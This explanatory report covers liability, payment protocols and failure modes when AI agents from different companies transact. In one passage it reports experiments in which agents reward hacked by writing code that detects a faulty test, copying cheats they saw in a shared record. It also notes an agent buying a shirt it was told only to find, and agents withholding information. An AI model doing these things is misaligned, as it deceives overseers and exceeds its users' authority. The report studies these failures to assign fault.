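| Malicious instructions spread between agents | Filter inputs and limit permissions | Joint security tests | Restrict agents to monitored channels |
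| Sellers' agents push prices up together | Review its own agents' reasoning | Sharing of monitoring data | Compare all sellers' prices and suspend agents |
| Many agents react to one signal at once | Very little | Very little | Impose delays and circuit breakers |

### Finding misunderstandings before an order

A shared vocabulary would have prevented the misunderstanding over "deadline" only if somebody had noticed that the word needed defining. Joint testing can reveal terms that nobody thought to define. The three companies would connect their agents in a test environment, place dummy orders, and compare the results with what the clinic wanted. A test order for Friday would have shown a truck leaving on Friday. If the testers had also simulated a failing refrigerator, they would have seen that nobody received a warning.

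One company can't run this test alone, because it can't inspect or copy the others' agents. Reid and colleagues suggest it could build imitations of them, but consider this less reliable. The distributor's engineers would probably give their imitation purchasing agent the distributor's own understanding of "deadline", so the test would pass even if the real agent understood the word differently.

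Visa's Agentic Ready programme already lets banks test payments by agents with live cards and real merchants. It expanded worldwide in late April 2026, according to The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments*. The tests cover security and steps such as enrolling a card and authorising a payment. Banks can use them to check whether an agent's payment goes through properly, but not whether the agent bought the right thing.

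No test will catch every misunderstanding, so the agreement can specify whose reading of a term prevails. Otherwise the purchasing company and the distributor could each truthfully say that its own agent had acted correctly, and the clinic would have to wait while they argued.

### Failures that no single company can see

Some failures become visible only when somebody compares several companies' agents. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations that adopted pricing software, which did not use language models. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose by roughly 36%, although the programs could not communicate with each other. Each owner would have seen only their own program setting prices sensibly.

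A marketplace's operator could watch for prices that rise together and suspend the agents responsible. The rules would have to require sellers to share what they know about their own agents, because a seller that profits from high prices has no reason to volunteer it.

Shoppers' agents could cause trouble too. Suppose an insurer cuts its price slightly and a hundred thousand agents switch to it within a minute. The insurer raises its price to cope with the demand, and all the agents move to the next-cheapest company, which then raises its price too. No agent has malfunctioned, and no insurer or customer could stop the cycle alone. An operator could slow it with a compulsory delay before each switch, or pause it with a circuit breaker like those on stock exchanges.

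Companies also learn about failures that others would benefit from knowing about. Reid and colleagues point out that public databases of AI incidents contain mainly the failures that became public, and that companies worried about their reputations keep quiet about the rest. A framework can require participants to report incidents to each other. Under such a requirement, if the carrier's agent had ignored a cooling forecast in March, distributors would have known before they trusted it with the clinic's order.

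A company may still withhold information if it expects its report to be used in a lawsuit. Aviation regulators have dealt with a similar problem by keeping some safety reports confidential and waiving certain penalties for people who report their own mistakes. Companies can also share less than their full records. In a 2025 trial by Swift, the network that carries messages between banks, 13 banks improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns but not their customers' data.

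### A spending limit that arrived too late

Reid and colleagues give an example of a company that sends an agent to buy server hardware on an online marketplace, with authority to spend up to $20,000. Maintenance problems stretch the negotiation with a supplier's agent over several days. Partway through, the company realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the system that controls access and permissions. But its agent checked the limit only at the start, so it closes a deal for more than $10,000. The company's practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process.

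Suppose the price was $18,000. If the agent had rechecked its authority just before committing, it would have found the new limit and stopped. The buyer could have arranged this check without anyone's help.

A cooling-off period would need the marketplace's cooperation, because it also binds the supplier. The deal might stay provisional for 24 hours, so a manager who saw an $18,000 purchase in that time could cancel it. This would work even if the agent's own check had failed, as long as somebody read the notice.

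Cooling-off periods have drawbacks. The supplier has to hold the hardware for a day without knowing whether the sale will go through. A buyer could also spend the day looking for a lower price and cancel if it found one, so the marketplace would need to limit the grounds for cancelling or charge a fee. A day's delay would also make some urgent orders late, as it would have with the clinic's medicine.

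Reid and colleagues also suggest that both agents state the terms in a fixed form before either commits, which would have suited the clinic better. If the form had separate fields for dispatch and arrival, the purchasing company's agent would have put Friday under arrival and the distributor's agent would have put it under dispatch. The software could then have stopped the order. With only a "deadline" field, both agents would have entered Friday and the order would have gone ahead.

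### How the Agent Payments Protocol works

Shared rules for agents are most developed in payments. Card networks had a head start because banks and merchants around the world already accepted their rulebooks and dispute procedures.

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. The current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, divides a purchase among five roles. The shopping agent finds the goods and the merchant sells them. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, supplies the means of payment, and a payment processor collects the money for the merchant. The fifth role is a trusted surface, a screen that shows the user what they are about to approve. AP2's designers treat every agent as a possible attacker, so the trusted surface must not use a language model and ordinary code must carry out all the checks.

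The user's authorisation takes the form of signed records called mandates. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers the payment for it. Suppose someone wants a pair of running shoes for at most $100 and doesn't want to approve the final purchase:

1. The shopping agent drafts two open mandates that contain the user's limits. They include the agent's public key, so that no other agent can use them, and should expire as soon as the task allows.
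2. The trusted surface shows the limits to the user, who approves and signs them.
3. The agent finds a pair for $85. The merchant sends it a signed checkout with the item and the price.
4. The agent signs a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate. Each is tied to a fingerprint of that checkout, so it is no use for any other purchase.
5. The credential provider checks the payment mandate against the user's limits and releases a payment credential.
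6. The merchant checks the checkout mandate against its own offer and the user's limits. Its processor confirms that the credential is for this checkout and takes the payment.
7. The merchant and the processor return signed receipts.

If the user is present, the trusted surface shows them the finished checkout and they approve it directly.

An agent must not present a second mandate under the same limits unless it has a receipt showing that the first was rejected. Otherwise it could buy a pair of shoes from each of five shops. A merchant can't see what the agent has shown to other merchants, so the credential provider is probably in the best position to catch an agent that breaks this rule.

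In a dispute, an investigator recalculates the fingerprints and checks that the mandates and receipts match. If they do, they are evidence of what the user approved and what each company saw. The specification does not cover how to decide the dispute or how long to keep the records.

It also does not cover one shopping agent delegating a mandate to another, so the clinic's suppliers would have a separate set of mandates for each payment, with nothing to connect them.

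### Who bears a disputed charge

When a customer disputes a card payment, the bank that issued the card can reverse it and take the money back from the merchant, which is called a chargeback. The merchant can contest it with evidence. Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026) sets out who loses by default when an agent made the purchase. Chargeflow sells dispute services to merchants, so it has an interest in alarming them, but law firms and a large payment processor describe the position similarly.

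| Situation | Who bears the loss by default |
|---|---|
| The customer alleges fraud, and the agent paid through a card network's agent programme | Usually the bank that issued the card |
| The customer alleges fraud, and the agent typed card details into an ordinary checkout | The merchant |
| The customer accepts that the agent acted for them, but the item, quantity or price was wrong | The merchant, unless it shows that the order matched the mandate and the listing |
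| The agent paid in stablecoins, digital tokens tied to a currency | The customer, because there is no chargeback |

The companies that write the rules have said little about agents' mistakes. According to Chargeflow, this was the position in mid-November 2026:

- Visa makes the cardholder responsible for whatever a registered agent provider does, as if the cardholder had made the payment. The agent may buy only within criteria that the cardholder set, and an order confirmation must stay available for at least 120 days. Visa has no separate procedure for disputes about agents.
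- Mastercard's public transaction rules do not mention agents. Its Agent Pay programme issues card credentials tied to a registered agent and records what the customer meant to buy, but Mastercard has published nothing on how it affects disputes.
- American Express promised in April to protect eligible cardholders from mistakes by registered agents. It has not said whether the merchant ends up paying.
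- OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol leaves refunds and chargebacks to the seller. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on 13 November, asks the user to approve every purchase. Under its terms, OpenAI does not decide or fund chargebacks unless the law requires it to.
- The Universal Commerce Protocol, from Google, Shopify and others, uses AP2 for payments and also leaves the seller responsible.
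- EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for chip cards, published a draft in September for storing what a customer approved. The draft does not deal with liability.

Visa's rules are recent. Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti (2026), in *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions*, date the first release to 18 April, and the clause on cardholders is in the 24 October edition. It is still unclear how much weight a bank should give that clause when a customer complains. According to Worldpay's *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, how the merchant, bank and agent platform divide losses is largely unresolved in any dispute beyond straightforward fraud.

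None of these rules makes the company that runs the agent pay the merchant. This is hard to reconcile with the argument that losses should fall on whoever could most cheaply prevent them. If an agent misreads "size 9" as "9 pairs", the company that runs it can fix the fault for every user, but the shop receives an order that looks valid.

American law leaves gaps as well. A customer who dislikes what the agent chose has a reason to claim the goods were "not delivered as agreed", which Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) calls buyer's remorse in disguise, and in practice the merchant bears the loss. For debit cards and bank transfers, FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* gives the example of an agent that buys the wrong replacement filter at double the price. The customer gave the agent access to the account, so the payment probably counts as authorised, and the customer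 loses the protection for unauthorised transfers.

A merchant with too many disputes can also come under Visa's monitoring. Chargeflow describes a hypothetical merchant whose customers dispute 0.6% of ordinary orders and 6% of orders placed by agents. If agents place a fifth of the orders, the overall rate is 0.2 × 6% + 0.8 × 0.6% = 1.68%. In the United States and Europe, monitoring generally starts at 1.5% if the merchant also has at least 1,500 fraud reports and disputes a month. The 6% is invented, and no public source reports the real figure.

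### Authorised, delivered and still wrong

Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), by the researcher Aashis Luitel, describes a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway, and the shop accepts the order because the user gave the agent general access to the account weeks earlier. The shop's record shows an order from the user's account, the agent provider's record shows the instruction, and the payment service's record shows the charge. All three are accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the instruction.

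Signed mandates would solve this problem if the shop insisted on them, because the user never approved a purchase. They are less useful in an example from Wagman's *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (2026). A user asks an agent to book a family holiday for $5,000. It books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, and accepts a counteroffer from the airline's agent that leaves out checked bags. Every payment is within the budget, and every company delivers what the agent ordered. Wagman argues that authorising an agent to spend money does not authorise it to make judgements.

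According to TinyFish's *When the first agent purchase gets disputed*, Visa's and Mastercard's public guides have no dispute category for agents, no field for the contents of a mandate, and no type of evidence for how an agent interpreted its limits.

Wagman proposes mandates that also record the user's priorities, such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". That condition would have stopped the flights but not the hotel. The user would have had to mention the distance to the beach as well, and nobody can list every preference in advance. She also wants rules that decide beforehand who pays for an agent's bad judgement, and a duty of loyalty for agents whose providers earn money from merchants. An agent that earns a commission on hotels might well prefer the one 40 minutes away.

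The European Commission's Digital Fairness Act, proposed on 11 November and not yet law, would address part of this. Chargeflow reports that an agent's provider would have to disclose payments or conflicts of interest and get the consumer's confirmation before such a deal. Consumers could also choose to confirm every contract, only those that meet limits they set, or none. In the US Senate, Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, also not yet law, would require certain agents to keep real-time records and NIST to identify or develop standards for proving that a user delegated authority. Luitel notes that the bill would not expressly require a chain of evidence across all the companies involved.

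Wagman doubts that private standards will settle who pays, because every company that helps write them would rather someone else bore the loss. The record so far partly supports her. Visa made cardholders, who don't write its rules, responsible for agents' actions. But card networks have sometimes imposed losses on their own members. When they introduced chip cards, they made whichever party had not adopted the technology bear certain counterfeiting losses, which gave banks and shops a strong reason to upgrade. American Express's promise to cardholders is another exception, although merchants may end up paying for it.

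### Open environments

A framework binds only the organisations that join it. If the distributor's agent looks for a carrier on the open internet, the distributor has to rely on voluntary systems instead.

An identity registry is a directory where companies list their agents, with credentials that others can check. A reputation system collects reports about how agents behaved in earlier deals. Project NANDA at MIT is developing a registry that combines the two, which many institutions would operate. Agents would have scores for qualities such as accuracy and timeliness. Reid and colleagues point out that the scores come from other agents' reports, and that no operator is responsible for whether those reports are honest.

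One party can corrupt such a score by registering many identities, which is known as a Sybil attack. Suppose a carrier has ratings from ten real customers that average 2 out of 5. It then registers 90 more agents, and each gives it a 5. The average rises to (10 × 2 + 90 × 5) ÷ 100 = 4.7, and a distributor's agent that compares carriers would probably choose it.

The remedy is to tie every agent to a verified person or company. The system could then trace all 90 ratings to the carrier and ignore them, which would return the score to 2. It would not detect favourable ratings from real customers' agents that the carrier had bribed or hacked.

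Fake identities may already be common. Security researchers who studied Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, found only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents, or roughly 88 agents per person. Running many agents is not dishonest in itself, but anyone who treated each agent as an independent opinion would have been badly misled.

Verified identity also makes it harder for a company with a bad record to come back under a new name. It gives less protection against a company that behaves well until the stakes are high. A carrier could earn a perfect score by delivering fifty $100 parcels on time and then steal a $100,000 consignment. Reid and colleagues add that language models tend to give too much weight to praise when they summarise reviews. They found no reputation system in use that both resisted Sybil attacks and corrected for this tendency.

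These remedies need an issuer of identities that everyone trusts, and none exists. A commercial platform can vouch for its own agents, but it has no reason to vouch for a competitor's agents or one that somebody runs on a home computer. No government has authority over agents everywhere. Reid and colleagues think a publicly funded standards body might be best placed to set up an issuer, but none has taken this on.

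They compare the gap to one that Let's Encrypt filled for websites. This non-profit issues free, automated certificates, which browsers use to set up secure connections. It can do this cheaply because it checks only that the applicant controls a web address. An issuer for agents would have to establish which person or company answers for each agent, which usually means examining documents. It would also need a way to tell everyone when it cancelled a credential.

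Emergencies are even harder to handle. If a popular tool directory starts distributing a malicious tool, agents at dozens of unrelated companies may start using it within hours. No single operator can stop all of those agents, and it is unclear whether an operator that halted other companies' business would have any legal protection.

### Who controls the rules

An organisation that runs a framework can write the rules to suit itself. Companies that took part in the UK regulators' discussions told the DRCF that dependence on a few model providers increased those providers' power and the risk of widespread failures. They asked the regulators to make sure smaller companies were not locked out. FBT Gibbons argues that private protocols will determine how disputes about agents' purchases are handled long before courts or legislatures do, and suggests that competition law may eventually have to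 deal with the companies that control those protocols.

One answer is to give the rules to an independent body. Google has handed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops login standards, to keep the protocol "platform-agnostic", according to Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*. The alliance set up two working groups in April 2026, and Mastercard contributed its system, Verifiable Intent, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*. Nishant Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, presents the two systems as complementary. AP2 standardises how people define and communicate consent, and Verifiable Intent standardises how others verify it as evidence.

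Since the transfer, Google can no longer change AP2 on its own. But large technology and payment companies are prominent among the alliance's members. Giving a message format a neutral owner also does not settle who pays when an agent makes a mistake, such as booking the wrong weekend.

For small companies, the terms are a bigger risk than the technology. Goodwin notes that large merchants can use contracts to shift the risk of disputed charges to the agent platform, while smaller merchants are less likely to have the bargaining power to do this. Joint tests and incident reports also take staff time that a carrier with two trucks doesn't have.

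Still, small companies could be worse off without a shared framework. If twenty companies each negotiated separately with all the others, they would need 190 agreements, and small companies would have the least say in most of them. With a common framework, each company signs once. AP2 also lets a merchant delegate its checks to its payment processor, so a small shop would not need its own cryptography. But small companies mainly need a say in the liability terms, which technical help doesn't give them.

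Incompatible standards are a more immediate problem. By October 2025, Visa, Google, and OpenAI with Stripe all had their own protocols, and Visa's first specifications applied only to its own network, as Finextra's *Visa launches Trusted Agent Protocol for AI commerce* reported. Reid and colleagues add that no institution is clearly responsible for connecting different vendors' identity systems.

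A Visa executive quoted in PYMNTS's *Visa Maps a Path to Agentic Commerce That Feels Familiar* expects fragmentation at first but regards common standards as inevitable. One sign of movement towards them is Visa's pilot of a service that supports four protocols, including its competitors'. But translating between message formats is easier than reconciling rules on who pays. An agent could buy the same $85 shoes through either of two compatible systems, but only one might protect the customer against the agent's mistakes.

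Some people favour open protocols because they don't want a central authority to decide which agents may trade. The systems that verify agents can still create such an authority. Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* lets merchants recognise "Visa-approved AI agents", and Visa can disqualify an agent provider from its programme. If most shops turned away agents without this approval, a provider that lost it would lose most of its business, even though no law barred its agents from buying.

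Supporters reply that somebody has to refuse dishonest agents, or a shop could learn nothing from a credential. Several approval bodies would help, as long as shops accepted more than one. Published criteria and a right of appeal would also make it harder for a network to exclude a competitor's agents and call it a security measure.

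## Whether every joint failure is somebody's fault

A liability rule or a signed record can identify the party at fault only if there is one. Some researchers think several agents can cause a loss together without anyone having done anything wrong. If so, a court could read every log from the clinic's three suppliers and still find nobody at fault.

### The disagreement

Reid and colleagues argue that some failures belong to a system of agents and can't be divided among its members. One of their examples is a simulation in which language-model agents shared a renewable resource, such as a fishery. With neutral instructions, the agents quickly used it up in most rounds, although a sustainable strategy was available. Each agent was pursuing its own task, and a company that told its agent to take less would have lost out to the others.

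The sociologist Charles Perrow made a broader version of this argument in *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that some accidents are inevitable, however careful the operators are, when the parts of a system interact in complicated ways and one failure quickly sets off the next.

The opposing view is that somebody always chose to connect the agents. A company may decide to let its agent take work from strangers, or to skip a joint test to save money. Even in the fishery, somebody chose to let several agents draw on one resource without a quota.

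The two sides partly address different questions. In negligence law, a company is at fault if it fails to take reasonable care, and what counts as reasonable depends on what it could have foreseen. Even if Perrow is right that nobody could have predicted a particular accident, a court could still find that the company ignored a well-known type of accident. Research on how agents fail is therefore also evidence about fault, because a company can hardly claim it could not have foreseen a type of failure that researchers had already described.

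### One word with two meanings

Reid and colleagues call a misunderstanding like the one over "deadline" a silent failure, because neither company's software has any error to report.

Inside one company, a form with fixed fields prevents many misunderstandings. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a contractor asks his company's assistant for a flight to Sydney. The assistant passes on the request as a sentence, and the booking agent assumes he is an executive leaving from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. With a form, the departure airport field would have been blank, and the booking agent would have stopped to ask.

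A form with a single "deadline" field would not have helped the clinic, but somebody may still have been at fault. Merchants have argued for centuries about what counts as delivery, and since 1936 the International Chamber of Commerce has published standard terms, known as Incoterms, that fix the point at which a seller has delivered. A court might well think it careless to let agents trade on an undefined "deadline" when such terms exist. The companies would have a better excuse if nobody in the trade had ever misunderstood the word.

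### Errors that grow as agents pass them on

Suppose the distributor's agent miscopies how long the container stays cold, writing 84 hours instead of 48. The carrier's agent therefore chooses a cheap 60-hour route, and a third agent tells the clinic to expect the medicine in good condition. The medicine spoils on the way, even though both later agents reasoned correctly from the information they received.

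Reid and colleagues cite a study of a chain in which one agent planned, another carried out the plan and a third criticised the result. A flawed plan was the best predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

However, the first error often matters less than the failure to correct it. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents discuss 7,300 problems in medicine, finance, coding and other fields. The groups got 3,543 wrong. The researchers analysed the 3,211 failures that lasted more than one round of discussion, and compared failed discussions with 500 successful ones.

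| Problem in the discussion | Successful discussions | Failed discussions |
|---|---|---|
| Error of reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Misuse of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Failure to recover from an error | 37% | 94% |
| Agreement reached too early | 20% | 71% |
| A wrong framing that persisted | 8% | 60% |

Agents in successful groups made as many reasoning errors as those in failed groups, but the successful groups usually recovered. Increasing a group from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures. Letting agents look up evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions. Pitre and colleagues used open-weight models, some of them small, so today's best models may fail less often.

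These results mean that more companies might be at fault. The distributor made the copying error, but the carrier could have checked the cooling time against the container's specification. If a company knows that a lookup prevents many errors and doesn't provide one, a court can assess that choice.

### How teams of agents fail

The best-known study of these failures, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025) by Mert Cemri, Melissa Pan and colleagues, used full records of what agents did to sort the failures into 14 types in three groups. Some failures came from the system's design, such as badly specified roles. Others were misalignment between agents, for instance when one withheld information or failed to ask for clarification. The rest were failures to check the finished work.

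The published data cover 1,642 traces from seven software frameworks and five models. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026), which re-analyses the data, finds at least one failure in 75.3% of traces. Design failures appear in 58.1%, misalignment between agents in 53.3%, and checking failures in 55.2%. The percentages overlap because one trace can contain several failures. Reid and colleagues classify roughly a third of all failures as misalignment.

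Small risks add up quickly over a long chain. If each handoff has an independent chance *q* of going wrong, the chance that at least one of *h* handoffs goes wrong is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*h*. In ChatDev, a framework whose agents play the staff of a software company, the median trace had 14 handoffs, and 62.1% of traces contained misalignment. A *q* of just under 7% would produce this result. The estimate is rough, because real handoffs aren't independent and the labels apply to whole traces.

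If a job passes through 14 handoffs and each is 93% reliable, most jobs would go wrong somewhere, even though each handoff might seem acceptable to the person responsible for it. Supporters of the no-author view could reasonably cite this. But when one company builds the whole chain, somebody there chose to have 14 handoffs and could have calculated how often the chain would fail. When an orchestrating agent finds its partners during the task, nobody may know how long the chain is until the work is finished.

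Cemri and colleagues' categories also leave out many failures. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) draws on research papers and on GitHub, where developers discuss problems with building, connecting and maintaining these systems. Of 50 failures sampled from this material, 39 did not fit any of the 14 types. This is probably because Cemri and colleagues looked at what agents did during a task, whereas many problems on GitHub begin with developers' work and are generally easier to connect to a person's decision.

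### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can pick up bad conduct from each other as well as bad information. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would always fail. Its instructions were not to get around the tests, and to report a task that it couldn't complete as specified. Cheating included writing code that recognised the faulty test and returned the wrong answer needed to pass it.

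When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Other agents worked in teams with a shared record of their teammates' submissions, and 33% of these cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. After a teammate's cheat appeared in the record with the label "accepted", 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of agents that saw only honest work.

Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours without labels. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

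Vaid traced the first cheats to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. The model was the same throughout and rarely cheated alone, but when lone agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. When team agents had an empty record and no such sentence, 4 of 68 did. In a company, people would have written that sentence and decided to let a faulty test accept work automatically, so the harm could be traced to them.

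The company could also have taken precautions. A warning from an honest agent held cheating to 20% when the record had no labels, but 82% of agents still cheated when the record had already labelled the cheat as accepted. The choice of model mattered even more. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The first 14 experiments used a single OpenAI model. The experiments are good evidence that cheating can spread in this way, but they don't show how often it does in ordinary business.

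### From one owner to several companies

The agents in these studies worked for one owner, and some of the risks should be smaller between companies. Cheating spread through a shared record, which companies that use A2A don't normally have. When Vaid gave agents a second problem in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Companies usually pass on results or notes, so bad conduct may not spread far between them. The risk would be greater in a marketplace with a common log, or where several companies work on the same code.

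Unchecked claims are a bigger risk when agents work for different companies. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied more than 2,500 runs in which each agent acted for a different principal. Every agent had its own documents, tools and instructions, which the others couldn't see. The 488 scenarios ranged from lawyers sharing a case to buyers and sellers with opposing interests.

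No agent in any of the runs went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. Agents sometimes repeated a calculation, but they checked facts only where the rules of the exchange forced them to. In an antitrust case, the lead agent reported that nobody had provided an expert's report, though it was in the files of an agent the lead had never contacted. In another scenario, a merchant's agent told a shopper's agent that an item would be back in stock in 18 days. The shopper's agent noticed that a warehouse list showed units available but still gave up on the purchase.

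A company would therefore be unwise to rely on its agent to notice another company's mistake. If the purchasing company wants somebody to confirm the delivery date with the carrier, it has to make that check a fixed step in the process. Once this is widely known, leaving out the check looks more like carelessness than bad luck.

The study has limits. Its "companies" were simulated, since one research team designed the scenarios and ran all the agents. AI tools did much of the labelling, and people checked the important cases. Shekkizhar and colleagues make claims about which failures occur, not how often. Real companies also have staff who can phone each other, and their software fits together less well than a laboratory's.

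### Bias along a chain of agents

Bias is harder to notice than spoiled medicine. A job application rejected because of bias looks like any other rejection, and people can detect the unfairness only by comparing results for different groups.

A joint failure can also build up along a chain in which every company passes its own audit. Suppose a recruiter's agent, a testing company's agent and an employer's agent screen applicants one after another, and each passes 80% of the men it sees and 72% of the women. American regulators use a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, which treats a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of discrimination. At each stage the women's rate is 90% of the men's, so each agent meets the rule. After three stages, 51.2% of the men and 37.3% of the women remain. The women's overall rate is 73% of the men's, which is below the 80% threshold.

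That calculation assumes each agent judges applicants without reference to the others. In many chains, later agents read what earlier ones wrote, which can change their judgement. Li, Gao and Wang (2026), in *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*, gave chains of four agents 70 dilemmas, such as who should have priority for an organ transplant. Each dilemma had three candidates who differed in age, gender and race. Each agent divided 100% among the candidates and gave its reasons, which the next agent read.

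The researchers used the Gini coefficient to measure how unequal each division was. For example, if one agent answers 60/20/20 and the next 70/20/10, the coefficient rises by half. With eight models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the answers became more unequal along the chain. The systems tended to favour younger people, women and Black people. Giving agents different professions or roles did not stop the trend, although an agent assigned to reflect on the earlier answers reduced it temporarily for some models.

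This is weaker evidence of growing discrimination than it seems. An agent that becomes more confident for a good reason also gives a more unequal answer. The test forced the models to choose between people whom a fair judge might have ranked equally, and those models are now old.

In *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had agents running on newer models predict whether students would pass a course. They planted the bias themselves by secretly telling some agents to favour one gender in borderline cases. They measured the effect by adding the fall in the favoured group's predicted failure rate to the rise in the other group's. For example, if the agents were told to favour women, and the rate for women fell from 30% to 20% while the rate for men rose from 30% to 35%, the score would be 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15.

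In one arrangement, one agent explained patterns in the data and another made predictions. With Gemini 3, biasing only the explaining agent gave a score of 0.228, and biasing only the predicting agent gave 0.476. Biasing both gave 0.497, which is worse than biasing either one alone but well below the sum of the two scores.

Another arrangement added a conventional statistical predictor, which did not use a language model, and an agent that judged between the two predictions when they disagreed. This cut the score by 74% on average when only the predicting agent was biased towards women. The protection was much weaker when all the agents shared the bias, because the judge then settled disagreements in the same direction. Gemini 3 scored 0.366, nearly twice the sum of the scores for each agent alone (0.188).

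Wu and colleagues conclude that interaction amplifies bias beyond the sum of its parts, but their results for mathematics students are less clear. When the planted bias favoured women, the combined score exceeded the sum for two of the five models and fell short of it for the other three. Bias can therefore grow or shrink along a chain, depending on the models and on whether anything in the chain provides an independent check. A company that installs such a check and measures the final results has taken a real precaution. Testing each agent separately may miss amplified bias.

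### The same bias in separate companies

The researchers in that experiment wrote the biased instructions. Earlier studies reviewed in *The Social Cost of Intelligence* (2025) found that, in ordinary use, agents often reflect the biases of their underlying models. Companies that use the same model can therefore have agents with the same bias, even if the companies never deal with each other.

Suppose three lenders each reject 20% of applicants. If their decisions are independent, someone who applies to all three has a 0.8% chance of three rejections (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If all three use the same model in the same way on the same data, the chance is 20%. Each lender's own records show a 20% rejection rate in both cases, so none of them could discover the difference alone.

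Using different models helps only partly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares more than 350 models. When two of them both answer a question wrongly, they give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, according to Reid and colleagues. With four possible answers, independent errors would match only a third of the time.

Evidence from real employers is more modest. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) examines applications screened by models from one vendor, pymetrics. Different companies shared 42 of its models, but very few people applied to two companies that used the same one. Of the people who made four applications through pymetrics, 10% were rejected all four times. Some of them would also have been rejected by four unrelated employers, so at most 10% were shut out because the employers shared a vendor.

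Human employers are also biased. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) cites a large experiment in which American employers were 2.1 percentage points less likely to contact applicants with distinctively Black names, with large differences between employers. An applicant whom one employer treated unfairly could therefore try a fairer one. *Monocultural Biases* finds that when employers rely on language models with correlated biases, some groups are more likely than others to face rejection everywhere.

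*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that the common objections to shared models fail and that the remaining ones are not decisive. A shared model may be more accurate and less biased than the people it replaces, and an employer that rejects one applicant usually hires another. The point about hiring is fair when applied to the total number of jobs, but it does little to help someone who is rejected for all of them because of the same mistake.

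Harm from shared models comes closest to being nobody's fault. Each lender sensibly chose a popular product, and the exclusion arose from their combined choices. The vendor is in a different position, because it knows how many customers it has and can compare results across them.

### Discrimination without intent

Discrimination law deals with part of this problem by not always requiring that someone intended to discriminate. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a power company required a high-school diploma or certain test scores for better jobs, which disproportionately excluded Black workers. The US Supreme Court held that a neutral rule with this effect is unlawful unless it is related to the job. US lawyers call this disparate impact, and UK law has a similar rule against indirect discrimination.

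An American applicant who brings such a claim must first show that a particular practice disadvantaged a protected group. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business. Even if that defence succeeds, the applicant can win by showing that the employer refused a less discriminatory alternative. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, but individuals can still sue.

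For a chain of agents, the hard step is identifying the particular practice. Congress made this easier in 1991 by letting courts treat an employer's decision process as one practice if nobody can separate its elements for analysis. In the example with three screening agents, the employer could hardly argue that the recruiter and the testing company played no part in its process. It would have to justify the combined result, even though each agent alone met the four-fifths rule.

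*Mobley v. Workday*, a case in the federal court for Northern California, concerns whether the software vendor is liable too. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's hiring software and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied.

In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed his disparate-impact claims to proceed but dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated intentionally. She held that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent in the legal sense, because the employers had allegedly delegated to it the job of rejecting some applicants and recommending others. A supplier of spreadsheets or email would not be liable on this basis, since employers delegate no part of the hiring decision to it.

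The judge also considered a hypothetical vendor that secretly designs its software to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers would not be liable for intentional discrimination, because they had not intended to discriminate. If the vendor couldn't be liable as their agent, nobody would be liable for the deliberate discrimination.

In May 2025 Judge Lin let the age-discrimination claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Workday objected that the applicants had sought different jobs from different employers, but the judge found that they had enough in common because they all challenged Workday's recommendation system. That July she included applicants whom Workday had processed with HiredScore, an AI product it had acquired. Both rulings were procedural, and neither decided whether the software discriminated.

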